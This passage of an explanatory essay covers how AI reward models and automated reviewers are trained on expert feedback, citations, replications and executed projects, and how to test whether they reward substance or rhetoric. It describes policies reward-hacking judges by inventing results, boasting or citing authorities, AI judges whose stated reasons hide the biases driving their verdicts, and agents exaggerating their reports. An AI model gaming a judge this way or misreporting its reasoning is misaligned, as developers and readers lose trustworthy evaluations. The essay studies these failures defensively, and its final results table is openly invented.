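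Words such as "transformative" fall between convention and falsehood. A reasonable rule is to let applicants use strong words for the importance of a question, which is a matter of opinion, but for a result only if it supports them. The model could then write "a critical open question" but not "a transformative 4-point gain". Applicants would probably lose little, since Qiu and colleagues found that funded applications to one foundation contained only about one more promotional word than unfunded ones of the same length.

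## Using citations and other later results in place of opinions

A reward model's labels still come from experts' preferences, however carefully a developer corrects the model. The alternative is to use what later happened to a piece of work. Citations are the obvious place to start because they exist for millions of papers and cost a developer almost nothing.

### Learning to predict citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* calls its method reinforcement learning from community feedback. The researchers began with 2.1 million preprints posted up to the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, since some fields cite more than others and older papers have had longer to collect citations. They kept a pair only if one paper had at least eight fewer citations than the other and at least 30% fewer. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

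Next they trained an AI judge to pick the more cited paper in each pair. The judge reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, without being given any criteria for what makes a paper good, then writes out its reasoning and gives an answer. It makes eight attempts at each pair. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

The judge then supplies the reward for a second model, which proposes research ideas. This model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited recent paper and writes eight follow-up ideas, each as a title and abstract. The judge compares every idea with the other seven, and an idea's reward is the share of those comparisons it wins. An idea that beats five others earns 5/7.

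The table gives the accuracy of the researchers' 30-billion-parameter judge before and after training.

| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Review scores at the ICLR conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
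| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

An answer counts as right only if the judge picks the same paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model, scored 81.6% on the first test without this training.

The tests are easier than they look. In the first test, the two papers in each pair differ by at least 32 citations, and one has at least twice as many as the other. For the review scores, the researchers used only the top and bottom tenth of each year's submissions and did not match them by topic. One pair consists of a theoretical result about neural networks and a word list for analysing sentiment in Amharic, so a judge could do well just by knowing what kind of work the conference's reviewers like. Eight ideas from one model will usually be much harder to tell apart.

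### What the controls leave out

Famous authors and fashionable topics could explain some of the judge's success, so the researchers built two further tests. One test used 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same subfield and quarter. The other used 245 pairs in which the two papers' titles and abstracts were very similar in meaning. The two main judges still improved by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, so they had learned more than which names and topics attract citations.

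Neither test controls for promotional wording, which can differ between two abstracts by the same scientist or on the same topic. The judge's only input is titles and abstracts, which are where authors advertise their work. Its success in predicting review scores and online attention doesn't rule out that it rewards promotional wording, since such wording may raise those too. The researchers could have tested this by matching the pairs on their share of promotional words, or by having the judge compare plain and inflated versions of the same abstract.

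The judge's written reasoning suggests that it considers more than a paper's content, though such explanations may not reflect how a model really decides. In one case, it chose Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models over a paper about a tool for extracting information from documents, partly because of the report's "brand power". It was right that the Gemini report would be cited more. In another, it preferred a company's report on a language model to a paper containing formal proofs. The researchers praise the judge for not "overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield".

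This reasoning is sensible for forecasting citations but less suitable as a basis for rewarding a model that writes proposals, because the model can mention a famous product in any of them.

### Rewarding ideas that nobody has tested

To evaluate the idea generator, the researchers had three leading language models vote on which of two ideas would be cited more. The larger generator's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with a judge that had not been trained on citations, the figure was 73.0%. Much of the improvement therefore did not come from community feedback.

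The three voters answered the same question as the judge that supplied the reward, and may share its biases. Their majority vote had matched real citation counts in 84.4% of pairs, but those pairs were abstracts of finished papers, for which the experiments had been run. The generator is instructed to write an abstract like that of a typical academic paper, so it reports experiments that never took place. One sample proposal describes successful tests in mathematics, programming and science, then promises "a scalable path to truly generalizable AI reasoning". One voter preferred it partly because it was "better-branded".

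The untrained model's proposal was about as boastful, so this example is no evidence that the training added hype. But it does show a weakness in the reward. Among real papers, an abstract that reports a large improvement often deserves more citations than one that reports a small one. A judge that has learned this will also score a proposal higher if it reports a large improvement, even though the generator can invent any result. Asking for a question, a method and a planned test, with no results, would remove the most obvious way to exploit the judge.

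*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* acknowledges that nobody has validated the ideas experimentally and suggests carrying some of them out.

### Citations as a correction to reviewers

*ReviewGuard* starts from a complaint about peer review, which is that conferences reject papers that later become influential. After training a model to imitate reviewers, the researchers trained it further on 5,567 accepted papers, this time rewarding ratings that matched later citations. Each paper has a target rating of one point for every five citations, up to a maximum of 10. The reward is

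10 − 1.8 × (distance between the model's rating and the target)

plus a bonus of 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and the model rates it at least 7. A paper with 30 citations has a target of 6, so a rating of 6 earns 10 and a rating of 8 earns 6.4. Unlike the paired comparisons, this reward doesn't adjust for field or date, so it favours busy subfields.

The researchers tested the model on 2,365 papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. They used a rank correlation to compare the order of the model's ratings with the order of the papers' citation counts. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

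| Papers | Number | Human reviewers | ReviewGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cited of the rejected papers | 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| All the rejected papers | 2,365 | not reported | 0.61 |
| Rejected papers from 2024 and 2025 | 355 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

The first row gives the paper's main comparison, but the researchers chose those 1,000 papers by their eventual citation counts, which an editor can't know for new submissions. The least cited hundred of the 1,000 average about six citations each, so the 1,365 papers left out have about six or fewer. Whether a paper gets one citation or three is largely luck, so no rating could order such papers correctly. Leaving them out removes the hardest part of the task, and the model's correlation rises from 0.61 to 0.78. The reviewers' correlation might also be different on the full set, but the paper doesn't report it.

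The 2024 and 2025 papers make a fairer comparison, and the model still does better. But some of the reported figures are hard to reconcile. A random fifth of the 2,365 papers gave a correlation of 0.79, which is much too far above 0.61 to be due to chance. The reviewers' average rating was 5.3 for the 100 most cited papers and 5.1 for the 100 least cited of the 1,000. That difference is surprisingly small if their ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with citations.

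The model is still weak at finding neglected papers. Of the 211 rejected papers with at least 29 citations, it rated 20 at 7 or higher, and reviewers rated three that highly. In a separate set of 91 rejected papers, 20 had at least 29 citations. The model's top nine included three of these, while nine picked at random would have included two on average.

A low correlation with citations also doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong. The conference had asked them whether to accept a paper, not how often people would cite it. One of the model's successes is MMBench, a benchmark for models that handle images and text. Reviewers rated it 5.25, the model rated it 7.70, and it later received 1,618 citations. Researchers cite a benchmark whenever they use it, so the count shows that MMBench was useful, but a reviewer could still have been right about flaws in the submitted version, which the authors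 may have fixed before publication.

Much of what predicts citations has little to do with the quality of the work. A simple statistical model that used the year, the venue, the authors' records and a numerical summary of the title and abstract reached 0.53, slightly better than the reviewers. *ReviewGuard* still reached 0.74 when it had only the title and abstract. Removing authors' names in one test had little effect. The researchers did not test whether rewriting a paper in a different style would change its rating, and they do not claim that the rating would stay the same.

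### Whether citations escape puffery

Citations are not a good remedy for inflated expert feedback, because the people who cite papers are mostly the same people who review them and are no harder to impress. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*, counted the 139 promotional words on Millar's list in 136,615 abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. An extra percentage point of such words, or about two words in an abstract of average length, went with 14% more citations a year, or 9% more after adjustment for the journal, year, field, number of authors and other features. For a paper with 15 citations a year, 9% is one or two more.

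Online attention showed the same pattern. For example, two extra promotional words were associated with 4% to 12% more mentions on Twitter. The link with citations weakened between 1991 and 2023, perhaps because readers got used to the words, but the link with online attention grew stronger. A judge that predicts both citations and online attention may therefore have learned to reward features linked to both, including promotional language.

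As with promotional words and grants, the papers that used these words may have been more important. Stavrova and colleagues had no measure of quality apart from attention, and all the papers had already passed review at leading journals. But merit may not be the whole explanation. In some of their analyses, though not most of those for first authors, promotional words were associated with a larger gain for men than for women, which would be odd if the words only marked good work.

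A 9% effect would rarely decide which of two papers has more citations. If the citation counts of papers matched by field and date typically differ from the average by a factor of about three, a paper with two more promotional words than an otherwise similar one would be cited more about 52% of the time. This is weaker than the 54.4% preference for jargon in ordinary training data, but here too a model could add the words to every abstract it writes.

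A more serious problem is that citations can favour results that turn out to be false. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared papers whose findings other researchers had tried to reproduce. Across 80 replication studies, papers that failed to replicate received an average of 16 more citations a year than those that replicated, according to Times Higher Education's *Studies that fail to replicate ‘get more citations’*. The gap was widest in *Nature* and *Science*, where eight papers that failed to replicate received 38 to 44 more citations a year than 13 that replicated.

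*A New Replication Crisis*, an account from Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's own university, UC San Diego, reports that people tend to go on citing unreliable papers as if they were true, long after a replication has failed. Critics disputing the papers are therefore unlikely to account for most of the citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to results they find interesting. Surprising results are more likely to be wrong and also more likely to be cited.

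Eighty papers is a small sample, and a few very famous ones could account for much of the gap among the 21 in *Nature* and *Science*. The replications were in psychology, economics and related social sciences, so they are weak evidence about physics, which supplied most of the pairs in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. The study also didn't examine wording. But a developer who trained a model on citations in these social sciences could well teach it to prefer the less reliable of two papers, even if every author wrote plainly.

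### Replication and forecasts of it

In a replication, another team repeats a study with new data. The result is an attractive label because it doesn't depend on how well the original paper was written, but it is hard to get enough replications. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which published its final results in 2021, planned to repeat 193 experiments and completed 50. Each took nearly four years on average and cost about $53,000. Studies that need only an online questionnaire are much cheaper to repeat and can take weeks, but even there, a few hundred replications would be a good result for a developer.

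Reliability alone would also be a poor target, because the safest way to propose a finding that replicates is to propose something everyone already knows. A developer could instead ask experts how much a result would matter if it were true, and multiply their answer by the probability that it is. A startling claim worth 8 points if true, with a 40% chance of replicating, would score 3.2, slightly less than the 3.6 for a modest claim worth 4 points with a 90% chance. Inflated writing could still raise the experts' estimate of importance, so they should see a plain statement of the finding instead of the paper's abstract.

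The probability can come from forecasts. For a study published in 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, after letting other researchers bet on which findings would replicate. The betting prices implied that 63% would, and 62% did. Findings with higher prices were also more likely to replicate, with a correlation of 0.84 between price and outcome.

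UC San Diego quotes Serra-Garcia and Gneezy asking why journals publish findings if experts can predict that they will fail to replicate. One answer is that journals ask reviewers a different question. Clinicians who read abstracts with spin similarly rated the trial as less rigorous but thought better of the treatment. A developer may therefore get a less inflated label from the same expert by asking "Would this replicate?" instead of "Is this a good paper?"

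A forecast is still an opinion, and a famous name or a confident tone might influence it, but unlike most opinions it can later be checked against a result. A developer could collect replication forecasts for 1,000 papers, replicate 50 chosen at random, and pay forecasters by their accuracy on those. Forecasters wouldn't know in advance which papers counted, so they would have a reason to be careful with all of them. The developer could also show some forecasters a plain abstract and others an inflated version, to see whether the wording changed their estimates.

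### Carrying out the idea

The most direct way to test a research proposal is to do the research. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and randomly assigned each of them an idea to carry out. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written the other 24. The researchers weren't told whether their idea came from an expert or the AI system. They could change details such as the choice of dataset but not the method, and each wrote a short paper on the results. Other experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then reviewed the papers and code.

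Experts had already scored the study's ideas as proposals, so each idea has two scores from 1 to 10, one from before the work and one from after it.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

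As proposals, the AI ideas scored significantly higher on all four measures. After the projects were completed, they scored lower on all four, although with only 43 projects these differences could be due to chance. There is stronger statistical evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further. A developer who had trained a model on the first set of scores would have taught it to write more like the AI system, which the second set doesn't justify.

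The original scores were also a poor guide to individual ideas. The scores before and after were weakly correlated for most measures, and the correlation was moderately negative for the excitement of AI ideas.

The way the AI system chose its ideas may explain part of the drop. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the system generated 4,000 candidates per topic and ranked them in a tournament. Choosing the proposals that look best out of thousands favours good ideas, but also ideas whose faults don't show on paper. The generator in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* also learned from tournaments between untested proposals, so its ideas could show a similar drop.

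Carrying out an idea doesn't remove opinion entirely, since the final scores came from reviewers who read the papers and might have been impressed by good writing. But the reviewers could see whether the method had worked. People assigned AI ideas spent fewer hours on them, an average of 94 compared with 113 for human ideas. Careless work is an unlikely explanation for the results, though, because reviewers rated the two groups about equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

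Si and colleagues gave each researcher up to three months for a project and paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. Projects took an average of 103 hours and received about four reviews at $50 each, so each idea cost nearly $2,900, not counting computing. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish. At the same rates, 1,000 ideas would cost about $2.9 million, and $20 an hour is low pay for an expert. Participants could also keep their projects and publish them, which a company might not allow.

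One way to reduce the cost is to train a reward model to predict how projects will turn out, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* lists as a step still open. The model would need results from real projects for training, and new results to check that a policy hadn't found proposals that only look successful. In fields where an experiment is a computer program, AI agents could run many of the projects. Someone would have to check their reports against the raw results, because agents can exaggerate too.

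### Where each outcome is available

| Outcome | Cost to the developer | Delay | Where it is missing or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Almost nothing | A year or more | Contracts, medical letters and other private documents |
| Replication | About $53,000 per experiment in cancer biology, far less for online surveys | Weeks to years | History, philosophy, literary criticism, one-off events |
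| Forecasts of replication | About $500 per paper for ten forecasts at $50 each | Days, but longer to check | The same fields as replication |
| Carrying out the idea | About $2,900 per idea in language processing, plus computing | Up to three months | Humanities, and research too expensive or dangerous to try |

Mathematics has an unusually good alternative to expert opinion, because a computer can check a formal proof. The check settles whether a theorem is true, but not whether it is interesting or clearly explained. In medicine, testing an idea may require a clinical trial that takes years and costs millions of dollars. An economist who recommends an interest rate can see what happens, but can't rerun the year with a different rate to find out whether the advice was good.

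Even when few outcomes are known, a developer can use them to check the experts. Suppose reviewers gave two groups of papers the same average score, but one group used far more promotional language. If 70% of the plain papers replicated and only 50% of the promotional ones did, the reviewers gave the promotional papers too much credit, at least for reliability. The developer could then lower the scores of promotional papers throughout the training set, including the thousands that nobody has tried to replicate.

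Even this check needs a fair number of outcomes. With 80 replications, a developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.31 between promotional language and failure. Having the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 would take 194 replications. A developer could easily miss a bias as small as those in most of the studies of wording.

Philosophy and literary theory, whose prose the Bad Writing Contest mocked, produce hardly any later results to check a judgment against except citations. No experiment will show whether a reading of Virgil was right. Law produces only a few such results, since most contracts never reach a court. In these fields a developer has to rely on what experts think after reflection and on whether the intended readers understand the text.

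## Testing whether the trained model responds to substance or presentation

A developer can test a trained judge with counterfactual pairs, as in the audit of human experts, even in a field without later results. Testing a model that writes takes more work because people have to read its output.

### Rewriting papers in both directions

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested five AI reviewers on 120 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference. They chose 20 papers from each of six bands of human ratings and removed the authors' names. Two language models then rewrote each paper along six dimensions, once to make it bolder or more elaborate and once to make it more cautious or plainer. The models were told to preserve the methods, results and meaning. The AI reviewers rated every version on a scale up to 10.

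The table gives the average change from the original paper's score.

| What the rewriting changed | Bolder or more elaborate | More cautious or plainer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical style | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
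| Vocabulary and sentence structure | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The framing of evidence and novelty affected scores most, and vocabulary hardly affected them. Framing the evidence boldly rather than cautiously raised by 13 percentage points the share of reviews that rated a paper good enough to accept. The same three dimensions mattered most whether human reviewers had rated the papers low or high.

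Training with such a reviewer would reward a policy more for boasting than for using long words. Reward models may differ, since those Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose jargon much more often than people did.

Testing both bolder and more cautious rewrites matters because rewriting also changes a text in unintended ways, and a reviewer may respond to those changes. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, Claude Sonnet 5 scored the bolder versions about 0.20 points below the originals and the cautious versions 0.36 points below, averaged over the six dimensions. Sonnet therefore scored the bolder versions higher than the cautious ones, and seems to have penalized the rewriting itself. A developer who had tested only the bolder versions would have concluded that Sonnet penalizes bold writing.

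Comparing the bold and cautious versions also guards against regression to the mean. A reviewer's scores vary from one reading to the next, so a paper with an unusually low score will tend to score higher the next time even if it hasn't changed. Under the standard instructions, papers that had originally scored 1 to 3 gained 1.05 points when their evidence was framed more boldly, while those that had scored 8 to 10 lost 0.19. Chance probably explains some of that difference. Both versions are measured against the same original score, so any luck in that score cancels out when they are compared with each other.

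### When a judge should respond to presentation

A good judge gives some weight to presentation, because a paper that nobody can follow is a worse paper. Li and colleagues accept clarity as a legitimate criterion. Their rewriters could reorganise the text and change captions and tables, and the automatic checks covered only structural elements such as references, equations and code. A version that emphasises the evidence may state outright a comparison that readers of the original had to work out from a table. Part of the 0.59 gap could therefore be a fair reward for clarity.

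One way to test this is to compare how each score changes when a paper is rewritten. The AI reviewers scored soundness, contribution and presentation as well as giving an overall score. When rewriting changed the overall score, the soundness and contribution scores usually followed that change more closely than the presentation score did. The reviewers seem to have treated bolder framing as a sign of better science.

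Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found that AI reviewers responded more appropriately in *Style over Substance?* They rewrote 504 ICLR papers to resemble the English of native or non-native speakers, without adding mistakes. The AI reviewers praised the presentation of the native-like versions a little more often, but the overall scores for the two versions barely differed.

If people answer comprehension questions about two versions equally well, clarity can't justify a difference in the scores.

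Telling the judge to ignore presentation doesn't work reliably. Li and colleagues repeated their whole experiment with stricter instructions, which demanded concrete evidence for high ratings and told the reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The average score fell from 6.3 to 4.9, but the reviewers did not become consistently less sensitive to rhetoric. The average gap between scores for bold and cautious framing of the evidence grew from 0.46 to 0.72. A developer who saw only the lower scores might think the judge had become more rigorous.

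### Confident and cautious wording

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and their team also made a confident and a cautious version of each paper. All six AI reviewers preferred the confident version, scoring it higher between 1.3 and 7 times as often as the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one.

The cautious versions, however, differed from the originals much more than the confident versions did. The originals had 1.5 hedges per thousand words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. A paper that hedges nine times as often as the original may deserve a lower score. Only two of the six reviewers scored the confident versions significantly above the originals, while all six scored the cautious versions below them. The main risk for training is therefore that a judge penalises caution and a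 policy learns to drop hedges the evidence requires. To test for this, the developer needs some pairs in which a hedge is warranted and others in which it isn't.

Other tests could copy the study's check for how much scores vary by chance. The researchers had each AI reviewer rate the same ten papers ten times. The noisiest reviewer's scores had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, so two of its reviews of an unchanged paper would differ by about 1.4 points on average. A change in one paper's score therefore means very little, but the average change over 504 papers has a standard error of about 0.08 points.

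The other check tested whether native-like English had made little difference only because the rewriting was too subtle. The researchers told three of the reviewers to give substantial weight to linguistic style and ran the test again. These deliberately biased reviewers preferred the native-like version 2.2 to 6.8 times as often as the other, so the test could detect such a bias.

### Whether the judge notices bad research

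A judge that gave every paper a 6 would pass all these tests. The developer therefore also has to damage the substance of some texts and check that their scores fall.

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested automatic reviewers on altered versions of nearly 150 papers on AI and language processing. They used a language model to turn a correlation into a causal claim, add a result the experiments had not produced, or shrink a result while leaving the conclusion unchanged. For comparison, they made harmless changes, such as switching from American to British spelling. The faulty logic did not significantly affect the automatic reviews. Newer systems may do better, but a developer should test one for this weakness before using it as a judge.

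The two kinds of test should be run together because a policy can make up for a penalty on one with a gain on the other. Suppose a judge takes off 0.4 points for a false conclusion and adds 0.6 for bold framing. A policy that states a false conclusion boldly then scores 0.2 points higher than one that states a true conclusion plainly.

Good presentation can also hide an error. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges on wrong answers, with and without an explanation. Plausible explanations lowered the judges' rejection rate by about 13 percentage points. When a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% with an empty one.

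Giving an AI judge a human example to compare against may not stop it from responding to wording. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) found that AI judges of peer reviews often give a reworded review a different score. Some judges that compared each review with a human-written one scored the reworded version lower, apparently because it sounded less like the human review.

### Ranks, institutions and citations

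Status cues need separate tests, because a judge may follow one cue and ignore another. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 252 papers and changed only the author's university. All nine gave the higher rating more often to a paper from a highly ranked university than to the same paper from a lower-ranked one.

For some models, the preference barely showed in the final ratings. Ministral 8B, a small model, gave tied ratings in about 94% of the comparisons for papers that the conference had accepted. But the researchers also calculated an average rating from the probability that the model assigned to each possible rating. If a model gives a 6 a probability of 60% and a 7 a probability of 40%, its average rating is 6.4. If the probabilities are 55% and 45%, the average rises to 6.45, but the most likely rating is still 6. By these averages,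 Ministral favoured the higher-ranked university in 69% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 27%. A developer who uses average ratings as the reward would pass this preference on to the policy, so the test should use the same kind of score as the training.

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, with a line saying that a person of a certain rank thought a particular answer was correct. On one set of medical questions, a version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54% right without any endorsement. A wrong endorsement lowered its accuracy by 2 percentage points if it came from a first-year medical student, 9 if it came from a chief resident and 36 if it came from a board-certified physician. The physician's wrong endorsements also made the model more confident in its answers.

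A model that gets barely half the questions right can reasonably follow a physician, and correct endorsements from physicians raised its accuracy by 38 points. But endorsements become a problem when they are part of the text being judged, because a policy can claim in any answer that a leading physician agrees. Mammen and colleagues tested only fairly small models, which answered questions instead of judging texts. A developer would have to repeat the experiment with the actual judge, attaching endorsements from each rank of expert to good and bad answers equally often.

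Citations have a less predictable effect. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, combined true and false claims with real and invented citations and showed them to seven models. Averaged over all claims, adding either kind of citation raised the share of responses that contained errors. Every model did worst on true claims with invented citations, where the error rate was 3 to 22 percentage points higher than for true claims without a citation. The journal's prestige made no consistent difference.

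Khurana and colleagues attribute these errors to the authority of citations, but a model that deferred to citations should have been more likely to accept a true claim. In three of the models, invented citations also reduced errors on false claims. Perhaps suspicious-looking citations made those models more likely to reject any claim that came with them. A developer who tested only false claims would have concluded that invented citations make these three models more accurate. The test set for a judge should therefore include sound and unsound texts, with each text appearing in three versions, one with a relevant citation, one with an irrelevant citation and one with none.

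### Why a judge's reasons are not a test

Reading a judge's explanations takes much less work than running these experiments. If a judge never mentions an author's rank, a developer might assume that rank didn't affect the judgment.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested that assumption on six AI judges. Each judge chose the better of two factual answers or two short stories and gave a reason. The researchers attached a label such as "written by an educated author" to each text, then swapped the labels and measured how much the judges' choices shifted. They also counted how often the judges mentioned the labels in their reasons.

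| Judge | Texts | Label | Shift when labels swapped | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Factual answers | Recent or old | 30 points | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | Recent or old | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Educated or uneducated author | 74 points | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | Black or white author | 3 points | 46% |

In the first three rows, the label had a large effect that the judge seldom or never mentioned. In the last row, Qwen referred to the author's ethnicity in nearly half its explanations, although swapping the labels hardly changed its choices. A developer who relied on the explanations would have missed the strong biases and worried about the weak one. Newer models may report their reasons more faithfully than these older ones, but a developer can only find out by swapping the labels.

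Developers can still use a judge's explanations to get ideas for what to test. One judge in *Justice in Judgment* wrote, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign", and a developer who reads this knows to test with other universities.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, describe a way to test a judge's verdicts and explanations together. They give the judge the same two summaries without labels, with true labels, with reversed labels, and with a credible-looking badge that carries no information. In a fifth condition, they give it reversed labels and then the true ones. They also measure how much the explanation changes when the verdict stays the same, which can show that a judge is fitting its reasons to the label.

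### A protocol for models that write

If the model writes text, the developer can compare the versions from before and after training on the expert feedback. Suppose its job is to summarise education research for teachers. The developer collects 200 studies that were not in the training data, with a file of results and notes for each, and has both versions write a summary from every file.

Specialists who don't know which model wrote a summary then list its claims and check each one against the file. Dycke and Gurevych define overclaiming as a finding that goes beyond the conclusions it rests on, and the same test works here. If the file shows only that quizzed pupils scored higher on one exam, "quizzes improve learning for life" is an unsupported claim. The specialists also count citations that serve only to impress. A model could reduce the number of unsupported claims and needless citations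 by writing very little, so the specialists should list the essential facts in advance and record which ones each summary leaves out.

Readability formulas can give a quick early warning of inflated writing. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that language models' short summaries of papers scored as harder to read than both human summaries and the papers' own abstracts on all seven formulas tested. But these formulas can't distinguish a necessary technical term from a needless one.

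Next, experts and teachers compare the two summaries of each study without knowing which model wrote which. The summaries should be about the same length, since padding alone can win approval. The developer can ask both models for 150 words. If a summary is more than 10% off, the developer can request a new one instead of trimming it, because trimming might remove the conclusion. A word limit can hide a habit of padding, so the developer should also record how much each model writes without one.

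*LLM or Human?* (2026) asked readers separately whether an abstract was of high quality, whether its language was clear and whether they expected the research to be of high quality. The last question is a useful check for puffery when two summaries describe the same study. If readers expect better research from one summary even though it reports nothing more about the study, the writing has changed their opinion of the science.

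Other teachers then answer questions about the studies, each having read only one of the two summaries. For *ReLay* (2026), a study of plain-language summaries of medical research, a language model drafted ten questions per abstract and medical annotators selected four. When three annotators chose from the same drafts, their selections overlapped by only 41%. The choice of questions is therefore partly arbitrary, and a developer who chooses them after reading the summaries could favour one model without meaning to. It is safer to write the questions from the original files, before either model has produced anything. Some of the questions should be ones the study can't answer.

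Finally, the developer adds some pairs with known right answers to the experts' comparisons. Each pair sets a plain summary of a sound study beside an inflated summary of a weak one, and the expert judges which study gives better grounds for changing how a school teaches. The inflated summary must contain enough detail to reveal the study's weakness. If experts often choose the weak study, their approval of the trained model is poor evidence that it has improved.

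### An invented set of results

The figures below are invented for a test in which experts make 200 comparisons and teachers make 200. Another 200 teachers per model answer five questions each, and a group of experts answers the same questions.

| Measure (invented figures) | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Experts prefer its summary | 36% | 64% |
| Teachers prefer its summary | 42% | 58% |
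| Teachers' answers correct | 78% | 66% |
| Experts' answers correct | 91% | 90% |
| Unsupported claims per summary | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Decorative citations per summary | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Teachers learned less from the trained model's summaries. The drop of 12 percentage points is unlikely to be chance. If two answers by the same teacher have a correlation of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 17 points. But experts preferred the trained model's summaries 64% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 71%, and teachers liked them better too, so a developer who measured only approval would call the training a success.

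The experts understood both versions equally well, so the trained model might be writing for specialists instead of teachers. That would be a fault, but not necessarily puffery. Writing for specialists wouldn't explain why unsupported claims nearly doubled or why decorative citations more than quadrupled.

Suppose the experts also chose the weak study in 14 of 40 planted pairs. Their approval would then be a poor guide, because inflated writing would have led them to choose the weak study about a third of the time. The developer should not release this model, and should check whether the reward model favours bold claims before choosing a remedy, such as retraining the reward model on counterfactual pairs.

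It helps to decide before the test what counts as success. A reasonable rule is that comprehension must not fall and unsupported claims must not rise, regardless of how expert approval changes. A model that people understand better and that makes fewer false claims is an improvement even if experts like its prose slightly less.

### When to repeat the tests

A developer can afford to retest a judge after every change to the reward model, the rubric or the language model that acts as the judge. Li and colleagues spent $29,166, mostly on rewriting the papers. The reviews cost about 20 cents each, so a developer who kept the rewritten papers could test a new judge on all 120 originals and the twelve rewritten versions of each for a little over $300.

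The tests with human readers cost far more, so it makes sense to save them for models the developer may release. During training, specialists can regularly count unsupported claims in a small sample of the policy's answers, because the policy may learn to exploit a weakness in the judge that the test before training missed.

The developer needs to test the model again for each new field, type of document or group of readers, since a model that judges research papers fairly may still overrate documents written in legalese. The developer also needs new texts once anyone has used the old ones to adjust the model. Even an unchanged model needs retesting from time to time, because the relationship between style and quality can change. For example, complex prose stopped predicting quality in papers that showed signs of AI help.
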